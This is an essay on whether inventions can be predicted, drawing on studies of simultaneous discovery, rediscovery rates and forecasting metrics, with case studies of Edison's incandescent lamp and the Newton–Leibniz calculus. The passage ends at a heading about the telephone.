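# Can inventions be predicted? The evidence from simultaneous discovery and technological surprise

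## What it would mean to predict an invention

Historians and sociologists of science have long asked whether anyone can predict inventions. Armies, companies and governments have asked too, for more practical reasons. Two famous cases suggest opposite answers. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so it seems the telephone was coming regardless of who filed first. But CRISPR gene editing, which adapts a bacterial defence system to cut DNA at a chosen place, surprised most biologists.

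The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make independently, sometimes almost at once and sometimes years apart. The word also fits inventions. A singleton is a discovery or invention that, as far as the record shows, only one person or team made. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery* that rivals who learn of a result mostly stop looking for it themselves, so some singletons might have become multiples if the rivals had kept looking. A technological surprise is a capability, or a use or spread of one, that informed observers did not expect when it came. A multiple can also be a surprise, since two teams may reach the same result in the same year without anyone outside their laboratories expecting it.

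Much of the interest in predicting inventions comes from the danger that some of them pose. Often the danger arises from a dual-use finding, a research result that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, such as a fact about how a virus spreads that would help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. Suppose a guardian had the job of protecting humanity from dangerous inventions. A ministry or an international agency could try to fill this role, but the strongest version of the guardian is an advanced AI aligned with human interests, meaning that it reliably acts for the good of the people in its care. Such a guardian could presumably read every paper and patent on the day of publication, but it might still be unable to predict the next dangerous invention. In that case, it could start protecting people from the invention only after it existed.

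The US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies already act as weaker guardians. They sponsored the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) because they wanted a way to forecast 10 to 20 years ahead, given how slow military research, planning and procurement are. The Council's committee said that early warning could not justify suppressing knowledge, and it thought suppression was impossible anyway. A more powerful guardian might disagree, but it would still need early warning.

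### The five questions

"Predicting an invention" can mean several quite different feats. The National Research Council defines technology forecasting broadly enough to take in the invention itself, its timing, its characteristics and performance, and its rate of diffusion. Splitting that up, and adding the inventor, gives five questions:

1. What will the invention do?
2. By what means will it do it?
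3. When will it come?
4. Who will make it?
5. How will people use it, and how will it spread?

A forecaster can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. The electric light is a good example because its inventor published his forecast.

In 1878 electric light in practice meant the arc lamp, a bright spark between two pieces of carbon. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, a history based on the laboratory records, puts it at perhaps 4,000 candlepower, against ten or twenty for a gaslight. That suited foundries and streets but not homes, so inventors wanted to "subdivide" the light into small lamps. They knew in principle that they could do this by passing a current through a conductor until it glowed. But platinum melted and carbon burned up, and Christopher Klein counts about four decades of failed bulbs after the first English patent, in 1841.

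Thomas Edison believed he had solved electric lighting in September 1878, about a week after seeing a set of arc lamps in a Connecticut workshop. In *Edison's Newest Marvel*, published in the New York Sun on 16 September, he promised to run a thousand lights, or ten thousand, from one machine. A station in Nassau Street would serve lower Manhattan through insulated underground wires. Householders would keep their gas fixtures, have a meter, and touch a small spring to turn on a lamp. The same wire would power a sewing machine or an elevator and cook dinner. The reporter added that light costing $2.50 to $3 with gas would cost 12 to 15 cents with electricity. Edison said the public would learn how bright and cheap the lamps were "in a few weeks", and would then give up gas lighting.

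Edison was right about what the lamp would do, even though good judges disagreed. William Preece, one of Britain's leading electricians, told an audience in early 1879 that subdividing the light was a will-o'-the-wisp. A critic named Williams, quoted in The Engineer's *This week in 1882*, called electric lighting "a complete and hopeless failure" wherever cost was a serious consideration. Gas lighting probably helped Edison, because anyone could look at a gas jet and see what a good electric lamp ought to do.

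He was wrong about the means. In September he had a spiral of platinum wire with a regulator that cut the current whenever the metal came near its melting point. His team built dozens of regulators, but the lamps flickered, broke or gave too little light. According to Invention & Technology, the team did not work out what electrical properties the lamp would need until around the end of the year. A lamp's power is its voltage times its current, and its voltage is its current times its resistance. A 100-watt lamp can therefore run on 10 volts and 10 amperes, with a resistance of 1 ohm, or on 100 volts and 1 ampere, with a resistance of 100 ohms. Only the high-resistance lamp is affordable across a whole district, because heavy currents need thick, expensive copper wires. Platinum has a high resistance only as a long, thin wire, and those wires broke.

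In October 1879 Edison changed direction. On the 22nd his assistant Charles Batchelor recorded tests of a short carbonized cotton thread in a very high vacuum. The thread had a resistance of a hundred ohms and glowed almost as brightly as a gaslight. It had taken thirteen months, rather than the predicted few weeks, to produce a promising lamp, and it took more than fifteen to reach the public display on New Year's Eve.

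Edison predicted that he would make the light bulb himself, and he was half right. American Heritage's *Edison and his team create light bulb* reports that Joseph Swan had worked with carbonized paper in England as early as 1860. The Engineer's *January 1880 Edison's electric light* recalls that Swan stated in the journal *Nature* that month that he had already tried a carbon lamp. Clancy lists Edison, Swan and the Russian Alexander Lodygin as rival claimants, which makes the light bulb a multiple.

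Edison predicted remarkably well how people would use electricity, and correctly foresaw central stations, meters, household motors and electric cooking. He was less reliable on price. In 1882, writing about an exhibition at the Crystal Palace, The Engineer claimed only that electric light promised to be as economical as gas. Edison was also courting investors, which is a reason to discount his confidence.

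Forecasters can also predict a device correctly and still miss its uses. The National Research Council gives the example of GPS, the satellite positioning system. The engineers who developed it for the US military never imagined that people would use it to track pets or Alzheimer's patients. The council also lists improvised explosive devices among the disruptive technologies that people assemble from well-understood parts. Forecasters who watched only for scientific breakthroughs would have had nothing to notice until somebody put the parts together.

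### From multiples to prediction

The hope that a well-informed guardian could do much better than Edison rests on an argument in three steps:

1. Many inventions are multiples.
2. So inventions follow from the state of knowledge at the time, more than from the particular person who makes them.
3. So someone who knew that state of knowledge well enough could predict them.

The claim that many inventions are multiples draws on a list of 148 cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected in 1922. Clancy objects that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible. Their compilers did not try to survey all the ideas that people had, so the lists cannot show how common it is.

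Merton gave the classic version of the argument that multiples show discovery to depend on the state of knowledge. Discoveries, he wrote, "become virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He noted that this idea was itself a multiple, and his partial list of people who had come upon it includes Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein. In a 1961 passage included in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would have made if someone had not forestalled them. Henry Cavendish is a standard example, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and other people made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts the argument from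 scientists' behaviour among Merton's more plausible ones. Scientists worry about priority, as people would if a rival were usually close behind.

That is decent evidence about problems on which several people are working. It is much weaker for ideas that nobody else was pursuing, and in its strongest form the claim is hard to test, because one can redescribe any singleton as a discovery that others would have made later. Merton's condition about attention also matters, because two groups with the same knowledge may work on different problems. Predicting from "the state of knowledge" therefore requires knowing what people are trying to do as well as what they know.

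Even if many inventions are multiples and follow from the state of knowledge, a forecaster could not necessarily have predicted them. With many people searching, someone may be likely to find an invention, but a forecaster has to foresee it before it exists. Suppose a hundred teams each try a different route, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95 per cent. A forecaster who knew those odds could say with some confidence that the invention was coming, but any route the forecaster named would have only a 3 per cent chance of working.

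Predicting the means is a worse problem, because a sufficiently full prediction is itself the invention. Anyone who could have told Edison in September 1878 to heat a carbonized thread of a hundred ohms in a very high vacuum would have given him the lamp. He already had part of the answer. In 1877 he had heated a strip of carbonized paper under a hand-worked air pump and watched it glow for about eight minutes, but he put the idea aside and a year later chose platinum instead.

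A defender of the argument could reply that Edison knew too little about the field, and he had indeed made little systematic study of earlier lamps when he spoke to the Sun. But the electricians who did know the field mostly thought the problem could not be solved. An observer with Preece's learning and Edison's optimism might have predicted correctly, but the argument holds only if such observers are possible for inventions in general, including those that nobody has announced as a goal.

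People can also sometimes predict a singleton, such as a machine so expensive that only one government will ever build it, from plans that have been public for years. Being a multiple is therefore neither the same as being predictable nor a reliable sign of it. How closely the two are correlated probably varies by field, and one has to look at cases to find out.

### Hit rate and coverage

People usually judge forecasters by their hit rate, the share of their forecasts that came true. Coverage is the share of the important inventions that arrived which the forecaster had named in advance. If a forecaster names F inventions, and H of them are among the I important inventions that arrive, the hit rate is H/F and the coverage is H/I.

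Hit rate and coverage can differ widely. Someone who names 20 inventions and sees 16 of them arrive has a hit rate of 80 per cent, but if those 16 were among 100 important inventions that arrived in the same years, the coverage is 16 per cent. Someone who names 1,000 and sees 90 of them arrive, all among the same 100, has a hit rate of 9 per cent and coverage of 90 per cent.

A guardian should mostly prefer the long list, at least for dangerous inventions. A false alarm wastes some preparation, but a miss may lead to a great many deaths, and correct forecasts about batteries don't make up for that. Roughly, if preparing takes resources worth C, an unprepared world would lose L, and preparation works, then the guardian should prepare whenever the probability of the invention is above C/L. If L is a thousand times C, the guardian should act on any invention with a probability above one in a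 thousand, and should expect most of its alarms to be false.

There are limits to this, because each alarm calls for its own preparation and people stop listening if there are too many. A forecaster can also cheat by being vague. "A new weapon will appear" covers every new weapon but doesn't help anyone prepare, so a forecast should count towards coverage only if it answers enough of the five questions for someone to act on it. Which answers are enough depends on the defence. A vaccine designer has to know the means, while an inspector would rather know who is working on it and where.

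A forecast can be useful without being accurate. The National Research Council committee would call a forecast successful if it led people to make decisions that turned out better than they would have without it. Edison's investors, including J. P. Morgan, paid for a platinum lamp that never worked, but their money kept the laboratory going until it developed a carbon lamp. Similarly, a warning that gets the mechanism and the year wrong might still be useful to someone guarding against a threat if it gets the right people to start work.

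Coverage is harder to measure than hit rate. One can check a hit rate just by going through old forecasts, but measuring coverage requires a list of what was invented, including everything that nobody mentioned, and somebody has to decide which inventions were important.

Coverage is probably also harder to achieve than a high hit rate. The National Research Council committee drew a notional curve of technologies by how often people cite them. Existing forecasting systems probably catch the ones that everybody cites. A highly disruptive technology may sit in the long tail, either because few people appreciate how much it would change, as with the jet engine, or because its market is not obvious, as with the World Wide Web. A forecaster could ignore the tail and still have an excellent hit rate. The committee also worried that many existing lists came from workshops and surveys of Western,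 English-speaking experts, most of them over forty. It wanted forecasters to include younger and foreign researchers and to collect "wild cards", meaning ideas that are unlikely to work out but would matter a great deal if they did. Most wild cards, by definition, never happen, so a forecaster who collects them accepts a lower hit rate in exchange for more coverage.

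## Lists of simultaneous inventions and how common they are

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas took their 148 cases largely from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, biology and mechanical invention. Kelly (2010) writes in *Convergence* that they combed through scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks, but their note to the list mentions only the histories. So they were mostly counting multiples that historians had already noticed. The cases run from 1420 to 1901. Most are scientific discoveries, such as sunspots, which four people discovered in 1611, and only the last thirteen are mechanical inventions like the sewing machine and the typewriter. Ogburn and Thomas knew the list was incomplete. They wanted to show that multiples were widespread and did not try to count them all.

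Ogburn and Thomas had no formal test for whether two people had made the same discovery, and followed historians' general practice. Their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. For example, Immanuel Kant suggested in 1755 that the solar system had formed from a cloud of matter, and Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a more detailed scientific account in 1796. Ogburn and Thomas counted this as one discovery made twice. They left out the circulation of the blood because they thought Cesalpino's contribution of 1571 was too different from Harvey's of 1616. When inventors' claims were still in dispute, they usually wrote "claimed by", as they did for the telescope's nine claimants.

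Some of the entries look odd now. The entry for the incandescent light lists Starr in 1846 and Jobard and de Changey in 1838, but not Edison or Swan. Another credits Goethe and Lorenz Oken with the idea that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, which anatomists later rejected. Merton remarked that scientists have occasionally arrived at the same errors independently.

Ogburn argued that inborn ability could not explain why people invented more at some times than at others, because its distribution may stay the same for very long periods, while the stock of existing tools and knowledge changes. He called the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention a half-truth, since people in earlier times may have needed medicine to keep babies alive even more urgently than his contemporaries did, and the need had not produced it. But he thought that once people had boats and steam engines,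 somebody was very likely to combine them. He and Thomas made the same argument about trains, in a line that Kelly quotes: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

Elsewhere Ogburn was more careful. He thought people had very probably invented the wheel only once, and admitted that rolling logs and domesticated animals did not explain where and when it was invented. He also asked why nobody had invented the aeroplane ten years earlier. It needed a light, powerful engine and many other things, and he said it was difficult to describe the conditions fully enough to fix the date at which an invention is due. A forecaster would need that description in advance, but Ogburn had trouble giving it even for inventions that already existed.

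### Merton's claim and the objections to it

Merton's *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) drew on a larger collection, usually reported as 264 multiples, although Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), in the newsletter Construction Physics, gives 261. Merton treated multiples as the normal case and singletons as "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He still thought genius mattered. In his view, other people would eventually rediscover whatever a great scientist had found, but it would take many of them to do so.

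Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He attributes many of the exceptions to accidents or experimental errors.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that such lists often treat different inventions as one because they share a general name. Charles Parsons, for example, often gets the credit for inventing the steam turbine in 1884, but Potter notes that Gustaf de Laval had invented a different type in 1882. Whether the turbine counts as a multiple depends on whether one means turbines in general or a particular machine. The economist Don Patinkin argued in 1983 for a stricter test, under which a scientist gets credit for a discovery only if it was the central message of the work. The Russian physicist Vasily Petrov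 produced an electric arc before Humphry Davy did, but apparently never tried to make a lamp from it, so Patinkin's test would presumably deny him a share of the credit for the arc lamp.

It can also be hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, but according to Potter, Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. The method of preserving food that Peter Durand patented in England seems to have been Nicolas Appert's.

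The most damaging objection is that the lists contain only successes. Merton conceded that when historians find a multiple, they ordinarily know who made the discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody knew how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton therefore concluded that if funding bodies cut "wasteful duplication" by supporting only one team on each problem, a supposedly inevitable discovery might not happen.

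The lists probably miss many real multiples as well as including some false ones, and nobody can say which error is larger. Merton thought that scientists and their biographers played down multiples because fights over priority embarrassed them. He gives the example of the surgeon William Halsted, whose biographer called him indifferent to priority but also printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine by about six years.

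### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton offered a different explanation of why multiples occur. Suppose that many people make attempts on each possible discovery, that every attempt has the same small chance of success, and that one success does not affect the other attempts. The number of people who make a given discovery then follows approximately a Poisson distribution, which is the standard formula for counting rare, independent events. If m is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the probability that exactly k people make it is

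P(k) = e<sup>−m</sup> m<sup>k</sup> / k!

For the hundred teams with a 3 per cent chance each, m is 3, and the formula also gives about a 5 per cent chance that none succeeds.

Historians have no count of the discoveries that nobody made, and the lists of multiples contain no singletons. But the lists do contain doublets, which two people made, and triplets, which three people made. Dividing one probability by the other removes everything except m:

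P(3)/P(2) = (m<sup>3</sup>/6) / (m<sup>2</sup>/2) = m/3

The usual breakdown of Merton's collection has 179 doublets and 51 triplets, which gives m = 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. With this value, the formula implies that about 43 per cent of possible discoveries are made by nobody, 36 per cent by one person and 21 per cent by more than one.

If the model is right, nearly two-thirds of the discoveries people make are singletons, so Merton was wrong to treat them as the exception. People would also miss a large share of the discoveries they could have made. Hundreds of multiples would still occur, because many people were making attempts and some of them happened to solve the same problem. Multiples would therefore be poor evidence that any particular discovery was inevitable.

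These percentages are sensitive to how multiples are counted and recorded, though. In Ogburn and Thomas's list, roughly 90 entries name two claimants and 34 name three, depending on how one counts teams and entries that end in "and others". That gives an m of about 1.1, which lowers the share of discoveries that nobody makes to about a third. Historians may also overlook doublets more easily than triplets, since a triplet has more claimants who might dispute the credit. If so, the true m is lower than the value calculated from the lists, and people miss a larger share of discoveries.

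The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful. If m is 1.1, a list like Ogburn and Thomas's should have about 0.5 entries with six or more claimants, but theirs has six. Some problems probably attracted far more effort than others. But Ogburn and Thomas marked five of those six entries "claimed by", so part of the excess may come from disputed credit.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued that any explanation had to include communication between scientists, because news of one success affects the other attempts. In 1986 Simonton ran computer simulations of six versions of his model, adding complications such as news of successes and failures and unequal chances of success. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger multiples, but they gave different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

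That result makes the 43 per cent figure hard to believe. If models with different numbers of missed discoveries all produce the same multiples, no list of multiples can show how many discoveries people missed. Simonton's model is still a useful reply to Merton, because it shows that many multiples can arise even if no discovery is inevitable. To find out how common multiples are, one has to start from a population of ideas and count the multiples among them.

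### Studies that start from a population

Clancy has collected several attempts to do this. The earliest is the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's survey, in the spring of 1966, of 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He asked whether anyone had ever anticipated (or "scooped") their work. Sixty-three per cent said it had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their projects on average, and so puts the risk at about 2.5 per cent per project. The two answers are compatible, since a scientist with forty projects at 2.5 per cent each has a 64 per cent chance of being scooped at least once.

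Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used records rather than scientists' memories to study structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team with a good model of a protein normally submits the model to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had independently been working on the same or closely related proteins. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Their figure is probably the best of these, because almost every finished project in the field leaves a record, although it would still miss teams that gave up early.

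Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers took up. They found 3,488, and 197 of them (5.6 per cent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. But the same author may have written both papers, and Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible.

Michaël Bikard looks for pairs of papers that later authors keep citing side by side in the same bracket, since such papers probably report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about four pairs for every ten thousand papers. His program could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and he had the full text of at least three papers citing both, so this figure can't be read as the true rate. In INSEAD Knowledge, he writes that some of these "paper twins" are more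 identical than others. He also notes that the method depends on scientists letting several teams share credit, which inventors generally can't do.

Patents give by far the lowest figure. Until 2013, US law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival had filed first. When two groups applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. Even if every decision involved a real simultaneous invention, the decisions would equal only 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

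Clancy also estimated how often people reinvent something that somebody has already patented. In a large sample of patents, examiners cited about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting a later application for lack of novelty. He estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections were serious enough to stop the later application altogether. Multiplying the two gives a reinvention rate of 8 per cent over a decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on this number. Some later applicants may have been copying, while other people who had the same idea may have searched the patent records and not applied.

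Potter wanted a figure for major inventions. He took the ones dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which left about 190, and looked for other people who had tried to make each one. He counted three kinds of evidence:

- A description of the invention counted if its mechanism could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own, though he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time.
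- A serious attempt counted if it used a plausible approach, even if it failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
- The strictest kind was a second success or near-success, as with Edison's and Swan's light bulbs.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55 per cent) had at least one of these. Potter found multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38 per cent). Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, who did not know of each other. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. The overall rate of multiples changed little between 1800 and 1970, and it was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

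Potter admits that many of his classifications were judgment calls, and he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent. Still, his study counts inventions without rivals as well as those with them, so it can estimate how common rivals were. More than half of the 190 major inventions had some rival effort, but Potter found no plausible rival for 85 of them. These results give Merton more support than Simonton's critics might expect, but less than Lemley needs to say "almost all".

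### Why the rates differ so much

Potter's 38 per cent is nearly two thousand times the 0.02 per cent from patent interferences. Part of the gap is real, because important problems attract more people. Potter looked only at inventions that changed history, whereas an average patent is a minor improvement that few other people would bother to make. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein's structure would bring, using only information that scientists had before they started work. Proteins with higher predictions attracted many more teams, and the most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team solved received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. Hagstrom's highly cited scientists were also more likely to report being scooped.

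The studies also allow very different lengths of time between rivals, and a longer window will include more of them. Interferences and protein submissions identify rivals working within a few years of each other. Potter set no such limit. He treats the telegraph as a multiple partly because Francisco Salvá proposed one in 1804, although Samuel Morse, apparently unaware of earlier efforts, did not begin until 1832.

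The count also depends on what is treated as the same invention. Potter can treat thirty reaping machines as thirty attempts at one invention, but a patent examiner compares specific claims and may see thirty different machines. Historians also search harder for forerunners of famous inventions than for forerunners of, say, a minor improvement to a pump. Lilienfeld's patent came to light because Bell Labs wanted to patent the transistor.

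News of an invention also prevents later multiples, so any count of completed work underestimates how many people could have made it. In 2000, the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues found that this change led to 5 to 15 per cent fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. This is some evidence that inventors drop work when they learn of a rival, but most of the overlap remained.

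How common multiples are therefore depends on what is counted. For an ordinary paper, a reasonable guess is about 2 to 3 per cent per project. For a major invention, the chance that somebody else made or nearly made it is perhaps a third or more, at least over a span of several decades.

### If the first inventor had stopped

Clancy uses these figures to ask what would happen if the first discoverer dropped an idea. Suppose p is the rediscovery rate, the probability that somebody else makes the discovery in any given year. The chance that somebody else makes it within 20 years is then 1 − (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>.

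| Rediscovery rate, per year | Chance of rediscovery within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.8% | 15% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 10% | 88% |

At 2 to 3 per cent a year, an abandoned idea is more likely than not to stay undiscovered for two decades. Clancy thinks the chance of discovery may be even lower, because the 2 to 3 per cent is a risk per project and projects often take longer than a year. If the average project takes two years, the chance that someone else discovers the idea within 20 years falls to between 18 and 26 per cent. He uses 10 per cent to illustrate the risk an important idea might face, but nobody has measured that risk.

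The calculation also assumes that every idea has the same constant rate of rediscovery. If that rate is 2.5 per cent a year, 40 per cent of ideas are rediscovered within 20 years. If instead a quarter of ideas have a rate of 10 per cent and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is still 2.5 per cent, but only 22 per cent of ideas are rediscovered in that time. Scientists spread their effort unevenly, so the true pattern is probably somewhere between the two.

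Wars and political divisions have sometimes cut scientists off from each other's work, which allows a rough check on whether they make the same discoveries independently. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. One might have expected both sides to keep making the same discoveries if these simply followed from the state of knowledge in 1914.

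During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had hardly studied. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But when Borjas and Doran studied what happened after the two communities came back into contact, they did not find a large change in how many papers mathematicians wrote or how often others cited them. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

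### Redundancy is not foreseeability

When the rediscovery rate is high, another inventor is likely to make the same discovery soon, which limits what anyone can achieve by stopping the first. Suppose someone persuaded a scientist to keep a dangerous result secret. At a rediscovery rate of 10 per cent a year, there would be an even chance that somebody else would find it within about six and a half years. At 2.5 per cent, it would take about 27 years to reach an even chance. Either delay might be worth having, but the shorter one would leave little time to build a defence.

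Even when several teams arrive at the same invention, an observer may not have been able to name it in advance. Rivals may work in secret, and each may think nobody else is working on the problem. When two teams had each submitted a model of the same protein, nobody outside the data bank could see the overlap before publication. Historians find multiples by starting from a finished invention, but a forecaster has to choose among the hundred teams before any has succeeded.

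The two properties do occur together in some fields, and structural biology is probably the best case for prediction. Anyone can list the proteins whose structures are unknown, and Hill and Stein's model could predict which of them would attract the most teams. An observer could therefore predict much of what researchers would find next, though not what the structures would look like. Rival efforts can also help a forecaster by putting an idea on the public record, as Lilienfeld's patent did for the transistor years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent. But a forecaster at the time would have had to pick it out from all the other patents for devices that nobody could build.

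Inventions without a visible goal are much harder to predict. Clancy concludes that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people work on them, so if one scientist gives up, it may be a very long time before another makes the same discovery. Potter doubts that this is much of a problem, because his list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and still shows a high rate of simultaneous invention. He calls this weak evidence, because he didn't separate them from inventions that everybody already wanted. Even a list that did so would leave out any important invention that nobody ever made.

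Ogburn and Thomas's list includes Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he reported in 1865. Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all arrived at similar results in 1900. This suggests that the discovery may have been bound to come by then, but biologists could have read Mendel's paper during the previous 35 years, and hardly any of them saw that it mattered.

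## The calculus and the telephone

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each invented the calculus, about ten years apart, and Bell and Gray each filed papers for a telephone on the same day. These are probably the two most famous multiples, but the dates alone do not show how predictable either invention was.

### Tangents and areas

The calculus grew out of two old problems in geometry. The tangent problem is to find the straight line that just touches a curve at a given point, which means finding how steep the curve is there. The area problem is to find the area under a curve. Greek mathematicians had solved both for a few curves. In the 1630s René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat began to describe curves by equations, which let mathematicians write down far more curves than the old methods could handle.

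Fermat had a rule for tangents by the late 1630s. He increased x by a small amount e, worked out how much the curve rose, divided by e, and dropped any terms that still contained e. Bonaventura Cavalieri, in Bologna, treated an area as if it consisted of infinitely many parallel lines. By 1647 he had found that the area under y = x<sup>n</sup> between 0 and a is a<sup>n+1</sup>/(n+1) for whole numbers n up to 9. John Wallis extended the formula to fractional powers in 1656, partly by assuming that patterns he had spotted would continue. Isaac Barrow, Newton's predecessor as professor at Cambridge, proved in lectures published in 1670 that finding tangents and finding areas are inverse problems, meaning that each undoes the other. But his proof was a theorem in geometry, and he did not build a method of calculation on it.

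Newton read Wallis and Descartes as a student in 1664, and by October 1666 he had written a tract with general rules for both problems. He imagined a curve as the path of a moving point and asked how fast the point's coordinates were changing. He also learned to write expressions as infinite sums, such as √(1 + x) = 1 + x/2 − x²/8 + …, which let him find the area under a difficult curve one term at a time.

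Leibniz, a German lawyer and diplomat who learned most of his mathematics in Paris after 1672, started from sequences of numbers. The differences between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and these add up to 16, the last square minus the first, because the squares in between cancel. Leibniz saw that a curve's slope behaves like a difference and its area like a sum, so the same cancelling should work for curves. In October and November 1675 he introduced the sign ∫ for a sum and d for a difference. Within a couple of years he had rules for products, quotients and roots that let people calculate without drawing a figure.

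### The two methods on one curve

Take y = x². In Newton's version x grows at the speed ẋ and y at the speed ẏ. (He adopted the dots only in the 1690s, but the reasoning is older.) In a very short time o, x increases by ẋo and y by ẏo, so

y + ẏo = (x + ẋo)² = x² + 2xẋo + ẋ²o²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o leaves

ẏ = 2xẋ + ẋ²o

Since o is vanishingly small, Newton dropped the last term. The slope is ẏ/ẋ = 2x.

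Leibniz instead gave x an infinitely small increase dx, which makes y increase by dy:

y + dy = (x + dx)² = x² + 2x dx + (dx)²

Subtracting y = x² leaves dy = 2x dx + (dx)². He ignored (dx)² because it is negligible compared with dx, so dy/dx = 2x. At x = 3 both methods give a slope of 6.

To find the area under the curve, one works backwards. Moving a step dx to the right adds a thin strip of height x² and width dx, so the area grows by x² dx. The quantity that grows by x² dx is x³/3, and Leibniz wrote this as ∫x² dx = x³/3. For Newton, the area grows at the speed x²ẋ, which leads to the same answer.

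Fermat's rule also gives 2x as the slope of y = x², and Cavalieri already knew that the area under the curve from 0 to x is x³/3, so the calculus produced nothing new for this curve. Newton and Leibniz added a single set of rules that worked on almost any curve, and they routinely used the solution of one problem, slope or area, to solve the other.

### Whether Leibniz copied Newton

Newton found the calculus before Leibniz, who was the first to publish it. Leibniz published his rules for tangents in a Leipzig journal in 1684 and his work on areas two years later. Newton showed his work to a few people but did not print a full treatise on it until 1704.

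Leibniz had seen some of Newton's mathematics. In 1676 Newton sent him two long letters through the secretary of the Royal Society. They dealt mainly with infinite series, and in the second Newton hid his main statement about speeds of change in an anagram that nobody could realistically have solved. That October Leibniz visited London and read *De analysi*, a short treatise Newton had written in 1669. His notes are about series. His manuscripts show that he had already been using his own notation for a year.

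In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society decided in Newton's favour. Newton was the society's president and drafted much of the report, and the committee did not ask Leibniz for his side. Historians who have since compared the manuscripts, such as Rupert Hall in *Philosophers at War* (1980), accept that the two men worked independently. But they had some of the same predecessors, which fits Merton's argument quite well. Leibniz bought Barrow's lectures in London in 1673, though historians disagree about how much he took from them.

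### What an observer could have predicted in 1660

A well-read observer in 1660 could have predicted much of what the calculus would do. Mathematicians were solving tangent and area problems for one family of curves after another, and it was reasonable to expect more general rules. In 1659 the Dutch mathematician Johannes Hudde published a mechanical rule for finding tangents to many curves. In the same volume, his countryman Hendrik van Heuraet showed how to turn the problem of finding a curve's length into an area problem.

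The means would have been harder to predict. The observer could have guessed that the rules would use small increments, as Fermat's did. A very good observer might have noticed that van Heuraet's result connected tangents with areas. But anyone who saw that this connection held for curves in general and could be the basis of a method would already have made much of the discovery.

The observer would probably have named Wallis, Fermat or Christiaan Huygens as the likely inventor. Newton was seventeen and had not yet gone to university, and Leibniz was a boy in Leipzig. The observer might have guessed correctly that the discovery would come within a generation, but could not have known that it had happened in 1666. Some of the uses were predictable, since Descartes had already used tangents in optics and Galileo had studied falling bodies. The spread was odder, because Leibniz's notation took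 over on the Continent while British mathematicians kept Newton's dots into the nineteenth century, partly out of loyalty.

### From several telegrams to speech

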